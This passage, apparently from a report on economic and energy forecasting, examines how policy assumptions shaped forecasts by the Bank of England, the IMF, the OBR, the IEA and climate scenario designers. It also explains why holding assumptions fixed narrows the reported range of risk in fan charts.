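In February 2021 the Bank projected that unemployment would rise from about 5% to a peak of about 7.8% later that year. Under its pandemic furlough programme, the government was paying most of the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them. The programme was due to end on April 30, and the Bank assumed that it would. In March the Chancellor extended it to the end of September. In May the Bank lowered its projected peak to about 5.5%, but even this was too high. By the end of the year unemployment had fallen to about 4%.

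The wrong end date explains only part of the error. Furlough did end in September, when more than a million people were still on it, and unemployment kept falling. The Bank had therefore also overestimated how many furloughed workers would lose their jobs. In its defence, the economy had reopened by September, which it had not fully done in April.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that between 2015 and 2025, a simple statistical model that predicts unemployment from its own recent values was more accurate than the Bank at short horizons. The model's typical error was about 70% smaller for the current quarter and 20% smaller a year ahead. The Bank attributes this partly to the changing end dates for furlough, but admits that its errors were relatively large at other times too. For the current quarter, the Bank's typical error was 0.8 percentage points over the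 whole decade, but only 0.2 points in both 2015–2019 and 2022–2025. Nearly all of the current-quarter error must therefore come from 2020 and 2021, when the government repeatedly extended furlough.

The second case came in August 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices. The Bank forecast that inflation would peak at just over 13% at the end of the year. It assumed that a typical household's energy bill would rise to about £3,500 a year in October, and that the government would offer no help beyond what it had already announced. The governing Conservative Party was choosing a new prime minister, and both candidates had promised measures to reduce household bills. On September 8 the winner, Liz Truss, limited the typical bill to £2,500. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October.

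The Bank's September estimate of the peak was just under 11%, so the new policy probably accounts for most of the gap. But a reader who expected help with bills could not have corrected the August forecast just by subtracting two points from peak inflation. The subsidy lowered inflation immediately, but it also left households with more money to spend on other things, which the Bank expected to add to inflation later. The recession in the August forecast would also have needed revising, and few readers have the model needed to work out these changes.

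### IMF loans and American tariffs

The IMF has a particular reason to assume that governments will keep their promises, because its loans are conditional on them. When it approves a loan, it publishes forecasts that assume the borrower will carry out an agreed programme of budget measures and reforms. If the staff expected the programme to fail, they would find it hard to recommend the loan.

Greece is the best-known example. The May 2010 programme projected that the economy would shrink by 5.5% between 2009 and 2012, and that unemployment would reach 15%. The IMF's own 2013 review found that the economy had shrunk by 17% and that unemployment had reached 25%.

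The evidence on other borrowers is less dramatic. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reports to the fund's board, not to its management. In 2014 it found that most short-term forecasts for countries with IMF programmes were unbiased, but that forecasts tended to be too optimistic for the unusually large loans that attract the most attention. Its 2021 evaluation of programmes from 2008 to 2019 was more critical. Growth had consistently fallen short of projections, and the office warned that such optimism erodes public support for reform. Even so, it found that countries grew faster with a programme than they would have without one.

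Broken promises are only one cause of these shortfalls. In 2013 Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh compared European countries' planned budget cuts with the errors in their growth forecasts. Each additional 1% of GDP in planned cuts was associated with growth about one percentage point below forecast. Forecasters had underestimated how much the cuts would reduce growth, so some forecasts were too high even though the governments did what they had agreed to do.

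The IMF assumes that countries without an IMF programme will continue their existing policies. This assumption became difficult to apply in April 2025, when the United States was changing its tariffs from one week to the next. The IMF counted only the tariffs announced by April 4 and published the result as a "reference forecast", with world growth of 2.8% for 2025. President Trump paused many of the new tariffs and raised those on China on April 9, before the report came out on April 22.

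The IMF handled this well by letting readers see how the cut-off date affected its forecast. It published a second forecast that left out the April tariffs, with growth of 3.2%, and a model-based estimate that included the changes of April 9. Those changes barely affected world growth in 2025, because higher tariffs between the United States and China offset the relief for other countries. The OBR now puts world growth in 2025 at 3.4%, closer to the IMF's forecast without the April tariffs. This does not show that the tariffs were harmless, because the United States later reduced some of them and other parts of the world economy did better than expected.

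In its next "reference forecast", in April 2026, the IMF treated even officially temporary American tariffs as permanent. The OBR does the opposite with fuel duty. It assumes that announced changes will happen, so it did not keep the duty at 52.95 pence in its forecast. Under that rule, the IMF would have assumed that the tariffs would lapse. Each body can reasonably call its rule neutral, but their forecasts would differ even if they agreed about everything else.

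### Assumptions that don't fit together

Forecasters often combine announced budget policy with the path of interest rates implied by financial markets. If traders expect tax cuts that the government has not announced, they may also expect the central bank to raise interest rates to contain the extra spending. The forecast will then include the higher rates but not the tax cuts. The Bank of England acknowledges that this can lower its growth forecast.

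Suppose traders correctly expect tax cuts that would add 0.5% to GDP and an interest rate rise that would subtract 0.3%. The table shows the result for forecasts that include both, one or neither.

| Tax cuts | Higher interest rates | Forecast change in GDP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Included | +0.2% | None |
| Left out | Left out | 0 | 0.2 points |
| Left out | Included | −0.3% | 0.5 points |

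The forecast with the correct interest rates and the wrong tax policy is the least accurate. A forecaster who replaced only the outdated rate path with an accurate one would make the error larger and even get the direction wrong, so forecasters cannot judge their assumptions one at a time.

The mismatch is less harmful for forecasts of government borrowing. Tax cuts and higher interest rates both increase borrowing, so including one of them is better than including neither. The OBR estimates that interest rates one percentage point higher would add £13 billion to the government's day-to-day deficit in 2029–30. If investors demand higher rates because they doubt the government's spending plans, the OBR's forecast includes some of the resulting interest cost but none of the extra spending.

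The Bank of England describes the problem as a possibility and does not say how often it has occurred. Measuring it would be hard, because market prices do not show how much of an expected rate rise comes from expected tax cuts. Bernanke lists fiscal policy among the standard assumptions that the Bank's rate-setting committee may not share. He recommends that the committee be "exceptionally clear" in warning readers when it does not share them. He advises against quietly adjusting other parts of the forecast to compensate, since this would mislead traders about the interest rates the committee thinks it needs.

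### When a fixed rule is better than a guess

Defenders of the rule argue that, even when governments don't do what they announce, readers can correct for a known assumption more easily than for a forecaster's private guess about politics. The fuel duty forecast supports their argument. Anyone who thinks the 2027 increase won't happen can add £4.3 billion to borrowing in 2029–30, because the OBR publishes the figure. If the OBR had given the increase a 20% chance and included a fifth of the revenue, the forecast would be closer to what most people expect, but it would not describe any policy that a government might adopt. Readers who disagreed with the 20% would also have to find out that the OBR had used it before they could correct for it.

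This defence depends on somebody publishing the correction. It is fairly strong for the OBR and for the IMF's tariff forecast of 2025. It is weaker for the Bank of England in August 2022, when readers had no official estimate of what inflation would be if the next prime minister subsidised energy bills. The Bank could not have known the details, but it could have shown the effect of, say, a £1,000 reduction in the typical bill without predicting who would win or what they would do.

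The rule also works best when policy is as likely to move one way as the other. In April 2025 nobody could say whether American tariffs would be higher or lower in a month, so fixing them at their level on a certain date was about as good as any other guess. By contrast, a forecaster who had predicted every year since 2011 that the government would not raise fuel duty with inflation would have been right every time. The furlough case is closer to fuel duty, since by February 2021 the government had already extended the programme more than once. When the errors are this predictable, the rule replaces the forecaster's political judgement with the government's account of its own intentions.

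The defence fails when governments plan around the rule. The British government extends its fuel duty freeze a few months at a time, so the forecast includes only the near-term cost. The OBR estimates that the latest delay will cost £0.6 billion this financial year and £0.8 billion the next. A freeze announced now for the whole period to 2029–30 would cost £4.3 billion in the year of the fiscal target. A series of short extensions would lose about as much revenue by then, but each would look nearly free when announced. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes the government as meeting its fiscal rules "with a buffer", and the buffer includes the £4.3 billion.

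Ministers have even more room to influence the forecast through public spending. The government has set detailed departmental budgets only until 2028–29, and for later years the OBR uses a spending total that the government gives it. Once commitments on health, defence and schools are funded, that total implies that other day-to-day budgets will shrink by 2.6% a year after inflation. Preventing those cuts would cost £11 billion in 2031–32, more than half of the £21 billion day-to-day surplus that the OBR forecasts for that year. In the October Budget, the government reduced forecast borrowing by lowering its spending total for 2031–32, without naming a service that would lose money.

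American politicians have used the rule in a similar way. Temporary tax cuts look cheap in a current-law score because their cost stops when they expire. The switch of baselines attempted in 2025 would have made the rule even easier to exploit, since Congress could have used the expiry date to lower the cost in 2017 and then ignored it when extending the cuts.

Optimistic spending plans explain only part of the repeated delays in reducing British borrowing since 2022. The OBR attributes the delays to weak growth and unexpected shocks, such as the energy crisis, as well as to government choices. But assuming that the government will follow its plans greatly affects forecasts of long-term risk. In its 2026 report on fiscal risks, the OBR assumed that the government would reduce borrowing as planned, and projected that public debt would start to rise unsustainably in the 2040s. When it assumed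 instead that the budget balance before interest payments would be no better in 2030–31 than in 2025–26, the unsustainable rise began in the 2030s.

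## Energy and climate scenarios read as the likely future

Like the OBR, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has to decide how far to believe government plans, but it must do so for energy policy in every large country and for projections that run to 2050. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* presents two scenarios. One assumes that governments stick to the laws already in force, and the other that they also carry out much of what they have proposed. The agency does not say which it expects, so readers who need a single number have to choose.

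### How the agency builds the two scenarios

The IEA's Current Policies Scenario counts only measures that governments have written into law or regulation. Its Stated Policies Scenario adds formal proposals and plans in official strategy documents, as far as the agency thinks markets, infrastructure and finance will allow. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (IEA, 2025) explains that neither scenario assumes governments will meet their climate pledges. Both assume the same population and GDP growth.

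Baseline scenarios need a rule for policies that end on a fixed date. The American budget baseline assumes that most temporary tax cuts will lapse, but the Current Policies Scenario assumes that energy policies will continue after their end dates without being strengthened. The Stated Policies Scenario assumes that they will keep being strengthened at roughly the earlier pace. For example, Japanese efficiency standards require new cars to use about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km by 2030, down from 5 in 2016. Both energy scenarios assume that carmakers will comply. After 2030, the fuel consumption of new cars stays at about 4 litres in the Current Policies Scenario but falls to about 3 by 2050 in the Stated Policies Scenario.

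The first scenario assumes more than the "current policies" in its name. The agency's modellers also assume that weak grids, integration costs and a lack of finance slow the spread of new technology. The scenario includes two outcomes that no law requires. In the IEA's chapter on it, *Expanding the world we know*, the world adds an average of 540 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year until 2035, about as much as in 2024, even though solar power can already compete on cost in many regions. Evans and Nam (2025), in a Carbon Brief article headlined *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030 – unless 'stated policies' are abandoned*, point out that in the same scenario electric cars never gain market share in India or the United States.

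Subtracting one scenario from the other therefore overstates the effect of the proposed policies, because part of the difference comes from pessimistic assumptions about technology. The table compares the 2025 versions, using figures from the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* and the two sources above.

| | Current Policies | Stated Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Policies included | Laws and regulations in force | Also formal proposals and official strategies |
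| Electric share of new car sales | Levels off at about 40% after 2035 | Above 50% by 2035 |
| Growth in energy demand to 2035 | 15% | 8% |
| Oil demand | 113 million barrels a day in 2050, with no peak | Levels off at 102 million around 2030, then falls slowly |
| Gas demand | Rises to 2050 | Rises until about 2035 |
| Warming by 2100 | 2.9°C | 2.5°C |

The agency says none of its scenarios is a forecast. In this report's terms, it publishes conditional forecasts for readers to compare and declines to call any of them the baseline.

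The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) says the Stated Policies Scenario is meant to reflect the "prevailing direction of travel", which comes close to calling it the expected path. The agency can clearly judge how likely an outcome is, since its monthly market reports forecast oil demand a year or so ahead. It also does so when it wants to rule an outcome out. Evans and Nam quote a passage of the 2025 outlook that calls sustained growth in coal demand "highly unlikely".

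### The return of the Current Policies Scenario

The Current Policies Scenario was a regular part of the outlook until 2019. When the agency dropped it in 2020, it said that it was "difficult to imagine" such a path "prevailing in today's circumstances", as Evans and Nam recall. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) instead attributes the decision to turmoil in energy markets and rapid policy changes during the pandemic, and says that the scenario was worth revisiting now that the crises had passed. This change from a reason based on probability to one based on timing let the agency bring the scenario back without having to say that rising demand had become more likely.

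American officials had been demanding a change for months. The 2024 outlook omitted the Current Policies Scenario, and oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios it included. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the idea of a peak "nonsensical", and some Republicans said that such projections discouraged investment in fossil fuels. The United States pays about 14% of the agency's budget. The Star's *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (2025) treats the return of the Current Policies Scenario as a concession, and Evans and Nam also attribute it to American pressure. The timing supports this explanation, but Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) notes that some analysts outside the administration also thought the Stated Policies Scenario unrealistic, so the agency may have had more than one reason.

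The outlook came out on November 12, 2025, early in the COP30 climate summit in Brazil. Much of the coverage presented its conditional figures as predictions. Inspectioneering (2025), a trade publication, wrote that the IEA "predicted under a current policies scenario" that oil demand would reach 113 million barrels a day by mid-century, 13% more than in 2024. Offshore Technology left the condition out of its opening sentence and wrote that the outlook "predicts an increase in oil and gas consumption through 2050". The Institute for Energy Research, an American free-market think tank, wrote that the agency "expects" demand to reach 113 million barrels a day.

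Fortune (2025) reported the opposite from the same document, with oil and coal demand "expected to reach a peak around 2030". It named the scenario in the next sentence and then mentioned the other scenario. The Oman Observer put both results in one headline, *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030*.

Some readers also mistook the new scenario for a revision of the previous outlook. S&P Global reported that the world would need new projects producing 25 million barrels of oil a day over the next decade, and called this a departure from the previous year's "base case", in which the risk of too little investment had "receded". But the 25 million figure comes from the Current Policies Scenario, which the 2024 outlook did not include. The Stated Policies Scenario, which appears in both editions, changed much less. Its projected oil demand was about the same for 2030 and some 5%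 higher for 2050. Its gas projection changed more, with demand peaking around 2035 instead of before 2030.

### The argument over which is realistic

Supporters of the Current Policies Scenario say that it fills a gap. The NCEA, an American energy research group, had complained that every projection in the 2024 outlook assumed that countries would carry out their transition plans, and that none showed the world continuing on its actual path. Some evidence supports them. The world used more oil, gas and coal in 2024 than ever before, and the 2025 outlook raised its projection of coal demand in 2030 by about 6%. American policy had just reversed, which cut projected US renewable capacity in 2035 by 30% in the Stated Policies Scenario. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) adds that the revived scenario is closer to the long-term forecast of the oil exporters' group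 OPEC, in which demand reaches 123 million barrels a day. That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OPEC's members benefit if companies and governments expect to need more oil.

The critics answer that the scenario does not continue the path the world is on. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* calls it more pessimistic than business as usual, because technological progress stalls and governments fail to deliver their policies. Evans and Nam write that the scenario would require Japan and South Korea not to implement their latest electricity plans, EU countries to miss their coal phase-out dates, California not to extend its clean-energy targets, and Brazil, Turkey and India not to start their emissions trading schemes as planned. The agency warns against the label "business as usual", since in a market where solar installations are growing quickly,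 business as usual would mean that they keep growing. Eco-Business' *More fossil fuels by 2050?*, an article about experts who object to the scenario, still used the label.

The critics are right about the name, but a scenario with implausible assumptions can still give a plausible figure. Oil demand could reach 113 million barrels a day in other ways, for example if Asian economies grow faster than the agency assumes while governments carry out most of their plans. A more useful test is whether demand is as likely to end up above the figure as below it. For the Current Policies Scenario, demand is probably more likely to end up below it, because the scenario assumes both no new policy anywhere and slow technological change. The Stated Policies Scenario is a better candidate for the middle of the range, though recent upward revisions to its coal and gas figures suggest that its fossil fuel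 projections have been too low.

Both sides choose the scenario they prefer and treat it as the default. According to the headline on Evans and Nam's article, fossil-fuel use "will peak" unless governments abandon their stated policies. This wording makes the Stated Policies Scenario the expected path and the other scenario a deviation from it. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* notes that many people were asking which scenario was most likely, and that different readers had settled on different ones.

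### The 2026 outlook

The war in the Middle East soon made both scenarios look dated. In August 2026 the agency forecast that world oil demand would fall by 1.56 million barrels a day that year, according to Argus Media's *IEA sees greater oil demand fall in 2026* (2026). Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID* quotes Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution, who thinks the disruption will hasten a decline in oil use that was coming anyway. But demand fell because the Strait of Hormuz closed and prices rose, which neither scenario had allowed for, so the fall is not yet evidence for the Stated Policies Scenario.

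The new edition of November 19, 2026 keeps both scenarios. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before. The agency put the possible longer-term response to the crisis in a separate "case", in which demand for oil and gas falls more steeply. *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), a summary of the agency's press release, reports that if the risks to shipping persist, the need for oil through the Strait of Hormuz could drop from 20 million barrels a day before the war to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million by 2035.

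Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, again said that none of the scenarios was a forecast, but also that he saw no "credible pathway" for the energy world to return to the way it was. The second remark is a statement about probability, but readers cannot tell from it how much weight to give the new case.

### How past projections turned out

The IEA's record on solar power is a strong reason to doubt scenarios in which growth stops. In 2009 the world had about 23 GW of solar capacity, and the agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The Economist reported in June 2024 that the world had passed that level in 2016 and had 1,419 GW by the end of 2023. Even Greenpeace, which assumed far stronger climate policy, had projected only 921 GW for 2030.

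The assumption that policy stays frozen cannot explain most of this error, because the agency's projections were still far too low when they included announced plans. The agency introduced the New Policies Scenario, the forerunner of the Stated Policies Scenario, in its 2010 outlook to take account of plans as well as laws. That scenario projected that solar capacity would reach 180 GW in 2024. Metayer, Breyer and Fell reviewed the agency's projections in 2015 and found that the world had reached 180 GW by that January. By the end of 2024, capacity was above 2,000 GW, more than eleven times the projection. Policy still explains part of the error, because governments adopted solar subsidies that nobody had announced in 2010, most importantly in China.

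Modellers also expected solar costs to fall much more slowly than they did. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast these costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that meant a fall of about 80% instead of the 23% implied by the average projection. The projections came from the large models that climate researchers use, not from the IEA, though the IEA made a similar mistake by overestimating the cost of finance. When it corrected this in 2020, its estimate of the cost of solar power fell by 20–50%. Partly for this reason, its main scenario that year had 43% more solar output in 2040 than the one from two years earlier.

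The solar error can't be divided neatly between policy and cost, because each affects the other. Subsidies lead companies to build more panels, and the price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time total capacity doubled. The projected growth from 23 to 244 GW is about 3.4 doublings, which would cut the price by 53%. The actual growth to 1,419 GW is almost six doublings, which would cut it by 73%. A modeller who knew the 20% rule but believed the capacity projection would therefore have expected panels to cost about three-quarters more at the end of 2023 than they did.

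The agency has also erred in the other direction. In 2023 Carbon Brief concluded from the IEA's data that global carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions could peak that year. According to the 2026 outlook, they might have peaked in 2025.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, uses a "reference case" as the main case in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. This case generally assumes that laws and regulations stay as they are. EIA publishes reviews that compare past reference cases with what happened. The errors have been fairly small for total energy use and large for fuel prices, and for years natural gas was the fuel EIA projected least accurately.

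A small error in projected total energy use can hide larger errors that cancel out. O'Neill and Desai (2005) studied EIA projections made from 1982 onwards and found that total energy use 10 to 13 years ahead was wrong by only about 4% on average. Over such periods, however, the projections of GDP and of energy used per dollar of GDP were each wrong by more than 15%, in opposite directions, and decisions by Congress had little to do with either error.

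The projections for power stations were much further off. *Halfway to Zero* (2021), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared EIA's 2005 outlook with what happened by 2020. EIA had projected that power stations would emit about 3,000 million tonnes of CO2 in 2020, but they emitted 1,450 million. Compared with the projection, electricity demand was 24% lower, and wind and solar farms generated 13 times as much power.

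Correcting the demand forecast alone gives emissions of about 2,280 million tonnes and removes roughly 46% of the error. If the fuel mix is corrected first, demand accounts for only about 30%. The rest of the error came from cleaner generation, mainly because cheap shale gas replaced coal.

The assumption that laws would not change also contributed to this error. The 2005 outlook assumed that the main tax credit for wind power would expire that year, but Congress kept renewing it. Wind and solar farms generated roughly 390 terawatt-hours more in 2020 than EIA had projected. Even if all of that power had replaced coal, it would have avoided about 390 million tonnes of CO2, or a quarter of the error. The renewed tax credits explain less than that, because some of the extra power replaced gas, and cheaper equipment would have made some of the farms profitable without the credits. Other policies,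 such as efficiency standards and limits on mercury from coal plants, also contributed, but demand and the price of gas probably mattered more.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate scientists have argued over a similar label for years. Around 2010, researchers agreed on four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which give levels of greenhouse gases for every year to 2100, so that climate modellers could run the same experiments. The number in each name is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times. The designers wanted well-separated pathways and took the highest, RCP8.5, from about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy.

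Riahi and colleagues (2011) described RCP8.5 as a world in which the population reaches 12 billion, incomes grow slowly, energy efficiency improves little and countries turn back to coal. But they also called it a relatively conservative business-as-usual case, and others kept using the phrase, partly because the teams behind the other three pathways had assumed some climate policy. Researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction had only RCP8.5 to represent inaction. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wrote that emissions without additional effort would lie between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, but many studies used only the upper end.

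The choice of baseline scenario affects the estimated benefit of climate policy. Studies often calculate this benefit as the damage under RCP8.5 minus the damage under RCP4.5. If the world was never heading for RCP8.5, this method overstates the benefit, much as a budget bill looks cheaper against a baseline with a larger deficit.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, argued that the emissions pathway RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year. It requires coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal, and leads to almost 5°C of warming. They put warming under the policies of the time at around 3°C. They asked researchers to label RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case and to include more plausible scenarios beside it, but not to stop using it.

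Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied in the same year that total CO2 emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of RCP8.5. They extended the comparison to 2050 with the IEA's Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios and still found RCP8.5 the closest match. Hausfather and Peters objected that the match depended on uncertain estimates of emissions from cleared land, and that emissions from fossil fuels were already below the pathway. The newer IEA figures support their objection. In the 2025 Current Policies Scenario, which critics call implausibly pessimistic, energy-related emissions stay near 40 billion tonnes a year until 2050. Under RCP8.5, which researchers used to call business as usual, emissions from fossil fuels and industry reach about 74 billion tonnes a year by then.

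A better defence is that the high-emissions scenario is useful even if its emissions are unlikely. Thawing permafrost or weakening forests could add more carbon to the air than models project, so concentrations could end up high even if emissions don't. Engineers who design sea walls need to know about unlikely but bad outcomes. A strong signal is also easier to separate from natural variation in the weather, and a study of what happens at 3°C is useful whether the world reaches that level in 2060 or 2100. In 2021 the IPCC judged emissions this high to have a low likelihood, but it kept a successor scenario, SSP5-8.5, in its assessment. These uses are legitimate as long as nobody presents the result as what will happen without new policy.

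The scenarios for the next generation of climate models leave out emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios, judged those levels implausible because of the falling cost of renewables, the spread of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Their "High" scenario assumes that governments roll back existing climate policies, and "Medium" assumes that those policies roughly continue.

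### How order and names suggest odds

A company planning for oil demand in 2050 has to decide how much weight to give each of the IEA's two scenarios. One puts demand at 113 million barrels a day and the other at less than 102 million, so every ten percentage points of probability moved from the lower scenario to the higher one adds more than 1.1 million barrels a day to expected demand. Since the agency publishes no probabilities, readers look for other clues to how likely it considers each scenario.

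The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gave mixed cues about which scenario was central. The Current Policies Scenario had the first scenario chapter and came first in the data tables. But the summary on the report's web page names the Stated Policies Scenario first, and Carbon Brief found that the text mentions that scenario slightly more often. The chapter order may have meant nothing, since it is natural to start with laws in force and then add proposals. Dourian, writing for the Arab Gulf States Institute, observes that the Current Policies Scenario drew the most comment. It was also new and politically contested, so reporters might have led with it wherever it appeared. Only an experiment could separate the effect of its placement from the effects of novelty and controversy.

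Leaving a scenario out sends a stronger signal. From 2020 to 2024, the outlook included no scenario in which oil demand kept rising to 2050, in effect giving that outcome a probability of zero. This was too low, whatever the Trump administration's motives for objecting. In 2025 the report put the same outcome at the front. If the agency had published probabilities, it would have had to defend both dropping the outcome and restoring it, and the odds probably hadn't moved that far in a year.

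It is hard to give scenarios neutral names. "Current policies" sounds like a description of the present, and "stated policies" sounds like something governments may not mean. The designers of the new climate scenarios avoided this problem by naming them after their level of emissions. But readers could easily treat "Medium" as the new business-as-usual scenario, because it lies in the middle of the range and roughly continues today's policies. Whether they would be right to do so depends on whether governments are as likely to weaken those policies as to strengthen them.

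## How fixing the assumptions narrows the reported range of risk

The middle scenario may give a sensible central figure, but a planner also needs to know how far from it the outcome could be. Forecasters who treat an uncertain assumption as a known fact leave out the ways it could be wrong, so their range will be too narrow even if the assumption is reasonable.

### The missing part of the variance

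Statisticians measure spread by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an outcome and the average, or by its square, the variance. As before, let y be inflation and x the change in energy prices. The distance between inflation and its average has two parts:

y − E[y] = (y − E[y | x]) + (E[y | x] − E[y])

The first part is the surprise that remains once the forecaster knows energy prices. The second is the amount by which the inflation forecast moves when energy prices differ from what the forecaster expected. Now square both sides and take the average. The cross-product drops out, because the first part averages zero at every level of energy prices, and this leaves the law of total variance:

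Var(y) = E[Var(y | x)] + Var(E[y | x])

A forecaster who fixes energy prices at x* reports only Var(y | x = x*), which corresponds to the first term. The second term is missing because a fixed price has no variance. If inflation is harder to predict when energy is expensive, a baseline with cheap energy also understates the first term.

In the earlier energy example, the three possible price changes have a standard deviation of 20%. Each 1% change in energy prices moves inflation by 0.03 points, so energy alone gives inflation a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Suppose everything else contributes 0.8 points. The true standard deviation is then √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 points, but a forecaster who holds energy prices fixed will report 0.8 points.

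A range that is a fifth too narrow understates the probability of a miss, and this error grows quickly with the size of the miss. The table assumes that misses follow a bell curve around the right centre.

| Size of miss | Chance with energy prices fixed | True chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 point | 21% | 32% | 1.5 |
| More than 2 points | 1.2% | 4.6% | 3.7 |
| More than 3 points | 0.02% | 0.27% | 15 |

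The forecaster's 90% range would contain the actual outcome only 81% of the time. That difference barely matters when planning for a typical year, but anyone who uses the forecast to decide how much capital a bank needs will be badly misled.

The more of the variance a variable causes, the more fixing it narrows the range. Fixing a variable that causes 10% of the variance makes the range only 5% too narrow, while fixing one that causes 75% halves it. Britain's fuel duty assumption accounts for less than 2% of the variance of borrowing three years ahead, so it hardly affects the range.

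### How the Bank of England built its fan charts

The Bank of England based the width of its fan charts on its past errors, not on a calculation with the assumptions held fixed. It used to publish these charts for inflation, growth and unemployment. According to Bernanke, the staff and the rate-setting committee started from the most likely path under the usual assumptions, then set the width from the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those of 2020. The central band covered 30% of the probability, and the whole fan covered 90%. The committee could then change a fan's width, which it rarely did, or make it lopsided, which it did more often.

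The Bank's past errors include misses that occurred because energy prices or interest rates didn't follow the assumed path, so the width of the fan included something like the missing second term. The centre of the fan still depended on the assumptions. In the energy example, such a fan would have the right standard deviation of 1.0, but it would be centred on the baseline of 2.0% instead of the forecaster's best guess of 2.3%.

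| Method | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance of inflation above 4% | Chance of inflation below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices fixed | 2.0% | 0.8 | 0.6% | 11% |
| Width from past errors | 2.0% | 1.0 | 2.3% | 16% |
| Forecaster's full view | 2.3% | 1.0 | 5.1% | 9% |

Using past errors recovers less than half of the missing risk of high inflation, and it exaggerates the risk of low inflation. It is still an improvement for anyone mainly worried about high inflation.

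The OBR's fan charts for British growth are built the same way. The OBR's *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts* explains that the 20% probability bands around its current-policy forecast reflect the size and distribution of past official forecast errors.

Past errors are a good guide only if today's assumptions are about as reliable as earlier ones. With the Strait of Hormuz closed, an assumption about oil prices was much less reliable than usual, and a fan chart based on two mostly calmer decades would have been too narrow unless someone widened it. Bernanke calls using past errors a defensible first step but notes that this doesn't account for changes in the economy or in the kinds of shocks that hit it.

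### Most likely and average outcomes

A fan can be wider on one side than the other. Bank Underground's *Unknown measures* (2023) explains that extra width above the centre of an inflation fan means a greater risk that inflation turns out higher than expected. The most likely figure (the mode) stays the same, but the average (the mean) moves towards the wider side.

The Bank used a shape called the two-piece normal distribution. It consists of the left half of one bell curve and the right half of another, joined at the mode. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the curve used below the mode and σ₂ that of the curve used above it. Then:

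mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁) ≈ 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁)

chance of an outcome above the mode = σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

With a mode of 2.0%, σ₁ = 0.8 and σ₂ = 1.2, the mean is about 2.3% and there is a 60% chance that inflation will be above the "central" figure. A reader who assumes inflation is equally likely to be above or below the mode will therefore misjudge the odds, even if every number in the fan chart is right.

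The November 2022 forecast was of this kind. The Bank's fan showed a chance of about 40% that prices would be falling. A symmetrical fan with the same most likely inflation rate, which was almost zero, would have implied a chance of nearly 50%. By the second formula, the upper half of the Bank's fan was about one and a half times as wide as the lower half.

The mean is reliable only if the judgement behind the skew is sound. Bernanke found that the committee's adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data and gave a false sense of precision. He recommended dropping the published means along with the fans and describing the balance of risks in words. A verbal description avoids false precision, but a reader can't work out an average from a statement that risks are "to the upside".

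### How well the fans matched outcomes

A fan is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To test this, researchers find the percentile of the fan at which each outturn fell. If the fans are well calibrated, about a tenth of outturns should fall in each tenth of the distribution. Too many in the lowest and highest tenths would mean the fans were too narrow.

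In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on the Bank's fan charts and on a statistical alternative, using forecasts from 2004 to early 2025. They used three versions of a test that covers all forecast horizons together.

| Forecast | Inflation: tests passed | GDP growth: tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England fans | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
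| Quantile regressions | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The alternative, quantile regression, estimates the edges of the range directly. It predicts a chosen percentile of the outcome from current conditions, as the Bank of England's *Beyond point estimates* explains, whereas an ordinary regression predicts the average. Repeating the regression for several percentiles shows the shape of the whole distribution. To find the 90th percentile, the method penalises an outcome above the fitted line nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about one outcome in ten ends up above the line.

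Aikman and colleagues predicted inflation from its recent average, people's expectations, the tightness of the job market, financial conditions and oil prices. Oil prices, expectations and the job market mainly affected the upper tail. A rise in oil prices therefore widens the range of possible inflation as well as shifting its centre, and a fan chart whose width is based on average past errors won't show the widening unless the committee adjusts it.

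Even so, the Bank's fan charts forecast inflation more accurately than the regressions in almost every comparison. The exceptions were in the tails three years ahead. For GDP growth, the regressions did better in the tails at horizons of one year or more, although they failed the calibration tests.

These results are evidence against the claim that the Bank's inflation ranges were too narrow. This is to be expected, because the widths were based on past errors that wrong assumptions had helped cause. But the evidence is weaker than two decades of quarterly forecasts would suggest, because the period contains only about ten non-overlapping two-year spans.

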